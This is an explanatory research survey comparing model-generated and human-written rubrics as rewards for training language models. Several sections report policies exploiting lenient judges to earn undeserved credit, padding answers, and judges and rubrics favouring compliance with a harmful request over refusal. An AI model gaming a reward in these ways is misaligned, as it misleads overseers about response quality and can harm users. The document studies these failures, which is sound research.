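When experts read rubrics and rate their quality, they score generated ones almost as highly as human ones. In a human study for *AdaRubric*, a system that generates rubrics, experts gave the generated rubrics between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 and human ones between 4.4 and 4.6. On RubricBench, generated criteria received an average necessity rating of 3.7, compared with 3.8 for human ones. Yet switching between generated and human rubrics changed accuracy on the same benchmark by more than 20 points.

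This can happen because, as in the warfarin example, the order of two responses depends only on the criteria on which their verdicts differ. Suppose two rubrics each have ten equally weighted criteria, nine of them identical. Responses A and B both meet those nine. Only A meets the tenth criterion in the human rubric, and only B meets the tenth in the generated one. An expert judging each rubric as a whole would probably rate the two about equally, because they share 90% of their criteria, but the rubrics rank A and B in opposite orders.

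Readers also interpret a rubric charitably, which a judge may not do. In an example that Dhole published, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Qwen3-14B wrote a rubric from her question alone. Five of its criteria add points, 17 in total, for behaviour such as recommending immediate transfer to a better-equipped hospital. The other five subtract 17 points in total, but they all describe good behaviour too. For example, one subtracts 4 points from a reply that does not downplay the urgency.

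A judge that followed this rubric literally would give a perfect reply 17 − 17 = 0 points, and each fault would raise the score. A reader would still understand what the model meant, and the wording would overlap reasonably well with the physicians' rubric. Errors like this may explain why physicians' responses scored −0.04 on average under rubrics written from the conversation alone, compared with 0.37 under physicians' own rubrics. When the model was given 20 random physician rubrics as examples, the average rose to 0.40, close to the physicians' 0.37. The correlation rose only from 0.43 to 0.47, so the examples did little to improve the ranking of responses.

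Rubrics with different criteria may also rank responses alike, because a careful answer tends to be good in several ways at once. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for grading attempts to reproduce the experiments in a research paper. When the generator had additional help, scores from its rubrics agreed much better with scores from the human rubrics. In the best setting, agreement came close to a human baseline, although the criteria had become only modestly more similar in meaning.

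Hong and colleagues also found that generated rubrics were often too fine-grained and gave scores that were too high. Inflated scores would not harm GRPO training if every response in a group gained the same amount, but if several responses reached the maximum, they would get the same reward even if they differed in quality.

### Editing a response to satisfy a rubric

Skalnes and colleagues propose a measure closer to what training does. They have a model edit a response as little as possible to meet every criterion in one rubric, and then they score the edited version with the other rubric. If both rubrics reward the same improvements, both scores should rise.

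Researchers edited GPT-5.6-Terra's responses to 105 HealthBench conversations to satisfy rubrics that three models had written from the conversations alone. With Claude Opus 5's rubrics, the edited responses gained a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously failed. With rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not reliably different from zero, even though the edits made the responses 46% longer on average. The three models had looked about equally good on standard measures, with moderate similarity and moderate correlations.

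Edits in the other direction also transferred poorly. Editing responses to satisfy the physicians' rubrics reliably raised their scores on the rubrics of only one generator, Qwen3.8-27B. The two kinds of rubric evidently reward different improvements to an already good response, but this test can't show which improvements are better. The error-insertion tests by Farrow and colleagues showed that the physicians' rubrics also have serious gaps.

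The rubrics agreed much more about what makes a response worse than about what makes it better. Responses edited to fail every generated criterion also failed between 55% and 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had met before. But these edits cut the responses to 42% of their original length, and responses shortened that much would score worse on almost any rubric. Edits aimed at a single criterion are a fairer test, since they shortened the response by only 8%. About half of the single-criterion edits that made a response fail a generated criterion it had met also made it fail at least one of the physicians' criteria it had met. Only 13% to 18% of those that made a response meet a generated criterion it had failed also made it meet one of the physicians' criteria it had failed.

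A generated rubric could therefore be good at stopping a policy from getting worse but poor at guiding further improvement. How far this applies to training is uncertain, because GPT-5.6-Terra's responses were already strong, whereas most policies in rubric experiments are small models that still fail many basic criteria. Training also changes a policy's general habits, such as how thoroughly it answers, and these changes can affect criteria that a minimal edit would not.

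## What do generated rubrics miss, and does the judge miss it too?

Generated rubrics often leave out requirements that a prompt implies but doesn't state, such as admitting that a task is impossible, asking for a missing number or refusing a harmful request. The judge reads the whole response, so it could detect such a problem even if no criterion mentions it. Sometimes it does, but the scoring formula doesn't let the problem affect the score. In other cases the judge misses the same requirement that the generator missed.

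### Impossible, incomplete and harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues describe two RubricBench pairs in which the generated rubric favours the worse response. In the first, a user wants generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for the MongoDB database and handles "all the cases". Full coverage is unrealistic because SQL is a large language and many of its features have no direct counterpart in MongoDB. One response is a partial converter presented as complete. The other explains why full coverage is infeasible and provides code for a stated subset of queries.

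The human rubric requires a response to acknowledge the problem, say which queries it supports and write working code for those. The generated rubric requires full coverage, as well as a specific parsing library and design pattern that the user never mentioned. The honest response wins under the human rubric but loses under the generated one, where it counts as incomplete.

In the second pair, the user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates. At 3% a year, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years, but at 5% it grows to about 519,000. The human rubric requires a response to notice the missing rate, avoid calculating from a guess and ask the user. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so the response that asks for the rate fails for having no result.

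The savings case is more debatable than the SQL case. Many users would be happy with an answer that calculates at 3%, says that this is an assumption and asks for the real rate, but that answer would lose points under the human rubric. The generated rubric has a more serious fault because it gives no credit for noticing that the rate is missing. A policy trained on it could learn to fill in missing figures without saying so.

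A third published case is a request for a fetishistic description of a real singer's body. The human rubric requires a refusal, and the generated rubric requires the sensory detail that the user asked for. This seems to be common on RubricBench's safety pairs, where judges chose the preferred response this often:

| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubrics | Human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.9% | 31.3–35.0% | – |
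| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 33.8% | 31.3–38.8% | 95.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | – | 25.3–28.8% | 88.8–91.3% |

The ranges cover different methods of writing or applying the rubrics. There are only about 80 safety pairs, so small differences between methods mean little. But every judge did much worse with generated rubrics than the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the wrong response about two-thirds of the time even without a rubric (first column), so the generated rubrics didn't create this problem. The models apparently left out a refusal requirement when they wrote rubrics, and they didn't prefer refusals when they judged without rubrics. This illustrates a *shared blind spot*, a requirement that the generator, judge and policy all tend to overlook, so that none corrects the others. RubricBench tests only the generator and the judge, but a policy that tends to comply with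 such requests would have the same blind spot.

The blind spot varies between models. Without human rubrics, reward models and judges fine-tuned for evaluation got between 30% and 64% of the safety pairs right. Developers could add a criterion about refusing harmful requests to every rubric. That might close much of the gap on these pairs, but they would have to check that it doesn't reward refusals of harmless requests.

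### Strict about the wrong things

The criterion about the unrequested Java library is strict but unnecessary. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each RubricBench criterion for both strictness and necessity, and rated 13.7% of generated criteria and 8.4% of human ones as high in strictness and low in necessity. At those rates, a generated rubric with 15 criteria contains about two such criteria, while a human rubric with five usually contains none.

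Generated criteria were hardly stricter than human ones on average (3.4 out of 5, against 3.3), but people were somewhat more likely to be strict about things that mattered. The correlation between strictness and necessity was 0.31 for human criteria and 0.13 for generated ones. An unnecessary strict criterion penalizes good alternative answers and reduces the share of the reward that depends on the important criteria.

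### A limit on the damage from missing criteria

No rubric can list everything that should affect a response's score. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, whose rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant remark about how calcium carbonate dissolves in acid gets the same 9 points. Few rubric writers would think to forbid that remark in advance.

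The paper derives a limit on how far such omissions can distort training. Suppose the true reward $U$ for a response depends on explicit criteria, which are in the rubric, and implicit criteria, which are not. With $w_E$ and $w_I$ for their weights and $f_E$ and $f_I$ for the yes-or-no verdicts on them,

$$U = w_E^\top f_E + w_I^\top f_I, \qquad R = w_E^\top f_E$$

where $R$ is the reward that training actually uses. Each training step moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ along a gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. If $g_U$ is the gradient for the true reward and $g_R$ the gradient for the rubric's reward, then

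$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The last term is the sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria. The square root measures how much the probabilities of the policy's responses change when its parameters change slightly. The error in the training gradient is at most the product of these two quantities.

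The two gradients differ only because of the missing part of the reward, $Y = w_I^\top f_I$. Adding the same amount to every response's reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so only the variation in $Y$ matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most the sensitivity times the standard deviation of $Y$. The published bound uses the total missing weight in place of this standard deviation. But $Y$ always lies within an interval whose length is the missing weight, so its standard deviation is at most half that weight, and the bound could be twice as tight.

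The actual error may be far smaller than the upper bound. In the warfarin example, leaving out the danger signs removes 3 points of weight. If all the responses list the signs, or none does, $Y$ is the same for all of them and the omission causes no error, but the bound stays the same.

Lowering the bound does not guarantee a smaller error either. Suppose the warfarin rubric lacks two criteria worth 3 points each, one for listing the danger signs and one for staying under 100 words, and every response meets exactly one of them. Every response is then missing 3 points, so the two omissions cancel out when responses are compared. Adding only the danger-signs criterion halves the bound, but the rubric then favours the long responses over equally good short ones.

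The result also depends on the assumptions that every criterion in the rubric belongs there and that the judge's verdicts are correct, so it does not cover the harm from a criterion that demands an unrequested library or from a lenient judge. It is a reason to look for missing criteria, but only a training experiment can show whether those a generator finds are worth adding.

### Why more generators may not help

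One way to find missing criteria is to pool rubrics from several generators. How well this works depends on whether the generators miss the same things. If five generators each miss half of the requirements, and their misses are independent, the share that all five miss is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

Now suppose that 40% of requirements occur to no model. Each generator still misses half overall, which means that it misses those 40% and one-sixth of the remaining 60%. The share that all five miss is

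$$0.4 + 0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^5 \approx 0.40$$

| Generators pooled | Uncaught if misses are independent | Uncaught if 40% occur to no model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 3% | 40% |

Testing the generators one at a time can't distinguish the two situations, because each generator misses half of the requirements in both. In the second situation, nearly all the benefit comes from the second generator. A source that also missed half of the requirements, but independently of the models, would help much more, cutting the share of requirements that no source catches from 40% to 20%. An expert might be such a source, although experts share blind spots too. Physicians' rubrics mostly failed to catch the wrong doses that Farrow and colleagues inserted into medical answers.

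In RubricBench, sampling more rubrics barely changed how often the models chose the preferred response. GPT-4o-mini chose it 48.0% of the time with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Asking the models to refine their rubrics repeatedly made no real difference either. Adding more human criteria did help. With two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash chose the preferred response 75.4% of the time, and with up to eight it reached 85.3%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5% to 72.7%.

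The OpenRubrics prompt recovers 47.5% of the human criteria in one attempt. If the misses were independent, four attempts together would miss only about 8%. The flat results suggest instead that each new sample mostly repeats the omissions of the earlier ones.

Another possible explanation is that a pool of 32 rubrics might contain the missing criterion along with dozens of unnecessary ones that outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the flat results largely to accumulating noise. Measuring how many human criteria the pooled rubrics recover would distinguish between the two explanations. The samples also came from one model at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether models from different companies would supply criteria that the others miss.

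### When the judge notices but can't act

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy that their panel of three judges preferred to the original model only when the panel had the rubric. The judges could detect the padding and factual errors that the rubric missed, but the rubric directed them to other criteria. A separate overall score from a judge that doesn't see the rubric, like the one in Weng's system, would have shown the decline.

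During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for things to avoid. These generated rubrics put 8.6% of their weight on things to avoid, compared with 22.5% in the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench.

Overall quality still fell with a better training judge, but by less. On a seven-point scale, it fell by 2.26 points on medical prompts when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was. On science prompts, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even in that last case, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of prompts.

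### When the judge gives credit for nothing

A judge can also misgrade criteria that are in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often training exploits such errors. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

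The effect also appeared on HealthBench. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a similar quantity, the fraction of criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge from another model family rejects.

Mahmoud's team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size:

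- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. For example, a judge might accept a bare warning about bleeding when the criterion also requires the signs of it.
- In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it.
- In 29%, the response was about the right topic but did not make the required point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The paper infers that the errors come from basic limitations of checking rubrics with a language model, not from the weaknesses of a particular model. That may be right, but the evidence is thin because OpenAI made both judges, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, wrote the descriptions that the team used to sort the errors. Similar proportions also don't show that the two judges were wrong about the same responses.

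The direction of the errors is better evidence that judges fail alike. The team compared five candidate judges, four from OpenAI and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with the panel's majority. All five gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit, on both medical and science prompts. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most extreme, giving undeserved credit on 37.1% of medical criteria and withholding deserved credit on 1.0%. Leniency is a particular problem in training because the policy becomes more likely to write whatever earns undeserved credit.

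All of these figures depend on the panel. The measure of exploitation counts an error only if all three panel judges catch it, so it leaves out any error that the training judge and even one panel judge both miss. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds and say they can't rule out failures common to all the judges.

They also propose a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measures how much less likely those responses would be without the rubric. This gap closes as the policy learns the rubric. Within each run, the amount it had closed correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, although the reward kept rising. The check can detect a policy exploiting the judge but not an incomplete rubric, because it measures progress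 toward that same rubric.

Judges also seem to do worse on harder material. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists, among the known biases of language-model judges, trouble with questions they can't solve themselves. In the Online Rubrics paper, judges' verdicts on human-written criteria matched people's less well on expert science and mathematics (an average score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance) than on everyday prompts (0.81).

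Sometimes the judge detects that a response fails a criterion but prefers it anyway. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required a complete function that the user could paste into a program. The judge found that one response lacked it but chose that response because it explained the problem better. A weighted sum prevents this mistake, since a response always loses a criterion's weight when the judge answers "no".

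### What the policy could say but doesn't

The policy, too, often omits things it can include. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on medical and science prompts, with and without showing them the rubric. Seeing the rubric raised their scores by 31 to 46 points. On medical prompts, for example, Qwen-2.5-7B went from 33% to 78% without any training.

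This suggests that the models could cover many of the points they had missed, but needed a prompt to do so. Part of the rise is less meaningful, because a criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq" contains the answer, which a model can copy. Still, RubricBench found a similar pattern in judges, which usually applied the human criteria correctly even though they had failed to generate them. Much of a shared blind spot may therefore come from failing to generate a requirement, which a single added criterion can fix.

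### Judges that prefer model writing

Models can also overlook requirements that are a matter of taste. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested whether judges recognize expert writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from well-written computer science papers, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of about the same length. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reported the study in September 2026, and Meta published it in full in October.

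The two models also served as judges, comparing replacements with the originals in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. GPT-5.6 then drafted instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section. Those rubrics strengthened the judges' preference for model writing, and the model's section scored higher than the expert's every time.

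The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so a section that summarized the whole paper scored well. The experts lost marks because they had deliberately left much of that out. The rubrics didn't require a section to be selective, and Mahmoud's medical rubrics lacked a similar requirement.

Li and colleagues corrected this without asking experts for any criteria. Their method works on the instructions given to the generator:

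1. Take a passage by an expert, along with the text around it, and have a model write a competing passage.
2. Generate a rubric from the surrounding text, following the current instructions, and have a judge score both passages.
3. Show another model, the optimizer, the instructions, the average difference between the expert's score and the model's, and the examples where the expert lost.
4. Have the optimizer revise the instructions to widen the difference in the expert's favour, "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
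5. Repeat, and keep the instructions that work best.

The instructions have a maximum length, so the optimizer can't keep adding requirements. In the first trial, the team used 52 sections from 13 papers and held out five of the papers for validation. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the generator, the writer and the judge, and Kimi-K2.6 was the optimizer. On the held-out papers, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The resulting rubrics reward sections that are concise, keep to their purpose and include only well-chosen details.

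The team measured which section the judges preferred. The claim that the judges were *wrong* is an inference from the quality of the original papers. It is plausible, but readers differ about the quality of writing. In *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025), expert writers annotated news articles and answers to questions, and they disagreed about whether a text was "slop", meaning poor machine writing. Meta's blind tests don't settle whether the experts' sections were better than GPT-5.6's, because the people in those tests compared a trained policy with its untrained version.

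A method that always favors the human text might also learn to detect human authorship instead of quality. But the learned rubrics score human sections above GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium and 0.37 for low. This counts against the concern, because there is no obvious reason the lead would grow with paper quality if the rubrics were detecting human authorship.

Li and colleagues also used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original in 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and in 19 of 20 stories. The tests are small and the judges invented the method, but the margins are large.

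Even the improved rubrics missed some faults. After one round of training, the team learned a second set of rubrics aimed at the policy's remaining weaknesses. On this set, where human writing scores 10, the trained policy scored 7.0 and the untrained model scored 10.4. Part of that difference is expected, because the optimizer was set up to find faults in the trained policy. But the difference also means that training had introduced faults that the first rubrics didn't cover. Another round of training, using both sets, raised the policy's score to 10.4, the same as the untrained model's.

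In the story experiment, the rubric and the judge both missed a large increase in sentence length. Human sentences averaged 17 words and the untrained model's averaged 13, but the trained model's averaged 27. Li and colleagues then added a reward from a small program that compares features such as sentence length and punctuation with the human original. Average sentence length fell to 20 words, but the judge's rubric score was 8.2 both with and without the program, so it did not reflect the change.

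### Do models from different families help?

Judges may favour their own writing, a bias that Wolfe also lists, and this is one reason to use a judge from another company. The bias can't fully explain Meta's result, because the preference for model writing persisted when Claude judged GPT-5.6 and when GPT-5.6 judged Claude. The lowest figure for any combination of writer and judge was 63.5%.

With the learned rubrics, experts led Muse Spark on held-out papers by 1.35 points when Muse Spark was the judge and by 1.79 when GPT-5.6 was. That difference would fit a slight bias by Muse Spark toward its own text. But when the generator had also seen the expert's section, the two leads were almost identical (2.51 and 2.49). If Muse Spark is biased toward its own text, the effect is small compared with that of changing the rubric.

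Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and a panel of language models chose which of two texts better captured a given style. Both groups were strongly influenced by who they thought had written each text, and they favoured texts they attributed to humans. A judge can therefore favour the features of model writing and still mark a text down when it attributes that text to a model.

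On RubricBench's safety pairs, combining judges from different model families would probably lower accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash judged with rubrics they had each written from the same prompt, they chose the preferred response 35.0%, 31.3% and 25.3% of the time, respectively. DeepSeek and Gemini must have both been wrong on at least 43% of the pairs, since their error rates add up to 143%. If the three judges' errors were otherwise independent, a majority vote would be right only 22% of the time, less often than any single judge. Voting helps when each judge is usually right, but models from three different companies were each wrong on most of these pairs, which are harder than typical ones.

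Using an optimizer from another model family did help in one of Meta's experiments, where the optimizer had to find what was wrong with Muse Spark's writing. Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 both produced rubrics that scored the experts' writing higher, but Muse Spark struggled to do so. A model may have difficulty detecting the faults in its own style, or Muse Spark may be a weaker optimizer. Testing all three on another model's writing would show which explanation is right.

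A second model family is most likely to help with the peculiarities of a single model, and least likely to help with a requirement that almost every model omits. None of these papers counts how often generators from different families omit the same criterion, and the five-generator example depends on that number. Researchers could easily estimate it by pooling rubrics from four or five companies' models and checking how many of RubricBench's human criteria are still missing. If the share dropped from about half to a few percent, the omissions would be mostly independent, but if it levelled off near 40%, adding more models would be a waste of money.

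## Do policies trained on generated rubrics end up worse?

Policies trained on generated rubrics end up slightly worse if the generator is given only the prompt, but apparently not if it is also given an expert's answer. The two most direct comparisons, which trained the same model on the same prompts with different rubrics, show this pattern. The differences in rubric scores are only a few points, and neither experiment was large enough to settle the question.

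### An expert's answer against an expert's rubric

HealthBench suits this comparison because physicians wrote a rubric for every conversation. Gunjal and colleagues held out 1,000 of the conversations for testing and trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the others. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. In every rubric condition, it read the whole rubric and gave each response a single rating from 1 to 10.

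| Training signal | What experts supplied | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reinforcement learning | Answers | 20.4% |
| Rating with no rubric | Nothing | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | Answers | 31.7% |
| Reference-free rubrics | Nothing | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | Rubrics | 34.8% |
| Reference-guided rubrics | Answers | 35.9% |

The policy trained on reference-guided rubrics scored 1.1 points higher than the one trained on the physicians' own rubrics, and Gunjal's team calls the two comparable. But the references were clinician-approved answers that come with HealthBench, so both conditions relied on an expert who had thought about that particular conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can do without the expert, though it suggests that someone who already has expert answers may not need to pay for expert rubrics.

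Scores depended on how training used those answers. Imitating them gave 20.4%, rating responses against them gave 31.7%, and turning them into rubrics gave 35.9%. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written answers score poorly under its own rubrics, which may be why imitating them worked so badly. A generator can apparently write good criteria from an answer that omits much of what the physicians asked for.

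Without the answers, the generated rubrics scored 3.9 points lower, only 0.3 points above a single rating against a reference answer. The paper nevertheless describes even its weakest prompt-specific rubrics as significantly better than that rating.

The choice of generator also made some difference. Gunjal's team had six models write reference-free rubrics, and the resulting policies scored as follows:

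| Generator, with no reference answer | Test score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

Training on GPT-4o's rubrics, written with no expert involved, came within 0.6 points of training on the physicians'. This was the best of six results, so it was probably a little lucky, and the paper gives the training set for this series as 4,000 conversations instead of 3,500. Training on physicians' rubrics beat training on a rating with no rubric by 10.9 points, and even rubrics from a generator no larger than the policy achieved 8 of those points. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from having a prompt-specific rubric, regardless of who wrote it.

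### Can 1,000 conversations detect a one-point difference?

Some conversations are harder than others, so the average score depends on which ones are in the test. Suppose that a policy's scores on individual conversations have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 30 points, and that the scores of two policies on the same conversation have a correlation $r$ of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between their averages over $n$ conversations is then

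$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 30^2 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.95$$

This gives a 95% margin of about ±1.9 points. The 1.1-point gap between the reference-guided and physicians' rubrics is well within that margin, while the 2.8-point gap between the physicians' and reference-free rubrics is outside it.

That spread is an assumption, and it may be too large. When Tkachenko and colleagues compared two policies on 500 HealthBench conversations, the standard error of the difference was 0.57 points, which would shrink to 0.40 with 1,000 conversations. However, they averaged three responses per conversation. If all the variation came from chance differences between responses, the standard error for 1,000 conversations with one response each would be 0.70. The margin would then be between 0.8 and 1.4 points, so a lead of 1.1 might or might not exceed it.

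None of these margins includes the variation between training runs, and Gunjal's team reports one score per condition. Their results suggest this variation could matter. A second table, about which parts of a rubric are useful, gives 37.2% for the full reference-guided rubrics instead of 35.9%. Both figures are for rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers, and the policy, the number of training conversations and the test appear to be the same. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from another way of combining the criteria or from another run.

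Two conditions that look identical therefore differ by 1.3 points, which is more than the gap between the generated and human rubrics. In the same table, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, which the paper treats as a minimal difference. If 37.2% is the better estimate for reference-guided rubrics, they beat the physicians' rubrics by 2.4 points, which exceeds the wider margin. The apparent tie is thus as consistent with a small advantage for the generated rubrics as with a small disadvantage, but a large disadvantage is unlikely.

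### Does the test favour physicians' rubrics?

The test probably favours policies trained on the physicians' rubrics. Physicians from the same project wrote the rubrics for both training and testing, and HealthBench reuses some general criteria across many conversations, so these policies were sometimes trained and tested on the same criteria. This makes it more impressive that policies trained on generated rubrics did about as well.

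But the physicians' rubrics may also have been at a disadvantage. HealthBench includes criteria that describe faults and carry negative points, whereas GPT-4o-mini is instructed to give a higher score to a response that satisfies all the rubrics. If the judge overlooked a minus sign, it would reward the fault. Some pitfalls in the generated rubrics have the same problem, but those rubrics put less of their weight on faults.

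A tie on this test also doesn't mean that the two policies are equally good in other ways. If training on either kind of rubric leads a policy to pad its answers, as training on the generated rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues did, the two policies could tie on HealthBench while both get worse in ways it doesn't measure. Comparing their responses without a rubric would have helped rule this out.

### Human rubrics against rubrics written from the prompt alone

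*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* compares policies trained on generated rubrics with policies trained on human-written ones. It uses two sets of prompts, one of general requests and one of expert problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The human-written rubrics average about 10 criteria for the general prompts and 18 for the expert ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 1,500 general prompts or 1,864 expert prompts, and held out 487 general and 332 expert prompts for testing.

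The generated rubrics came from o3-mini, which saw the prompt but no reference answer. Its instructions required criteria that covered every request without overlapping, tested one idea each and included any facts the judge would need. The criteria also had to be specific. For example, a vague one about verbosity should become a limit of 500 words. Each criterion received a weight from 1 to 10.

The first five rows of the table cover training on general prompts, and the last four cover training on expert prompts. The win rates in the second and seventh rows come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each policy's responses with the starting model's and was not given a rubric.

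| Measure | Before training | Rating, no rubric | Generated rubrics | Human rubrics | Human rubrics plus added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts, rubric score | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| General prompts, win rate | 39.0 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
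| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| Expert problems, rubric score | 33.6 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Expert problems, win rate | 31.9 | 44.0 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), accuracy | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Policies trained on human rubrics did better than those trained on generated ones on seven of the nine measures. They led by 2.2 points on the general rubric score and 2.1 on the expert one. Training on generated rubrics produced about 60% as much improvement on both scores. Under the same assumptions as before, the standard errors are about 1.4 and 1.6 points, so neither lead is conclusive by itself. But the two leads are similar, and the win rates were also higher with human rubrics.

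The human rubrics' advantage is much smaller on tests that other people designed. It is 6.9 points on AlpacaEval but disappears after correction for length, and neither kind of rubric improved the corrected score. The policy trained on human rubrics probably wrote longer answers, which AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour. The human rubrics led by less than a point on Arena-Hard and GSM8K, while the generated ones led on GPQA-Diamond by the equivalent of less than one question out of 198.

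In this experiment, generated rubrics also barely beat a rating with no rubric, whereas reference-free rubrics beat one by 8 points in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. The difference may come from the model that gave the ratings, which was GPT-4o-mini in their experiment and o3-mini in this one. o3-mini also wrote the generated rubrics, and a rubric may add little to a rating from the model that wrote it, since that model could consider the same points without it.

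The human rubrics may lead partly because they penalize particular mistakes. One published example asks for a plan to synthesize 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane from glyoxal. Five of the expert's 20 criteria subtract points for specific chemical errors, such as claiming that glyoxal undergoes an aldol condensation (it lacks the hydrogen atoms this reaction needs). The instructions for o3-mini allow only positive weights. However, the researchers didn't test whether the penalties matter, and Gunjal and colleagues found that removing pitfall criteria made no difference in their own work.

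### Adding generated criteria to human rubrics

The last column of the table shows the results when a model added criteria to the human rubrics during training. At each step, o3-mini made pairwise comparisons between eight responses from the current policy and eight from the previous step's policy. It listed differences that the rubric didn't cover, turned them into criteria and merged duplicates, which left about eight new criteria per prompt.

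The new criteria raised the rubric scores by a further 2.2 and 2.3 points, about as much as switching from generated to human rubrics did. Humans wrote all the test rubrics, so the improvement isn't just a result of training and testing on criteria from the same model. The human rubrics evidently left out useful requirements that a model could find by looking at responses. For example, some of the new criteria required the policy to avoid listing too many things. Without this requirement, training can lead to padded responses.

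When o3-mini saw one response at a time instead of comparing two, the added criteria raised the rubric scores almost as much, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 33.6%, below the untrained model's 34.7%.

The team added criteria only to human rubrics, although the method also works with generated ones, so we don't know whether generated rubrics with added criteria would also have reached 63.2 on general prompts. If so, there would be little reason to start with human rubrics.

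### Newer comparisons

In *EvoRubrics*, policies trained on generated rubrics did better than policies trained on physicians' rubrics. The method trains the generator alongside the policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. At each step the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and the judge scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. The generator gets a higher reward for rubrics that spread out the answers' scores, cover different topics and help the policy revise its answers. In the main version, it also gets a higher reward for rubrics that resemble the physicians' rubric. A self-supervised version uses no human rubrics.

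The policies trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, and the tests included 1,000 harder ones. Training with physicians' rubrics as fixed rewards raised the base model's score from 12.62 to 15.82. The self-supervised version reached 18.85, and the main version reached 20.80.

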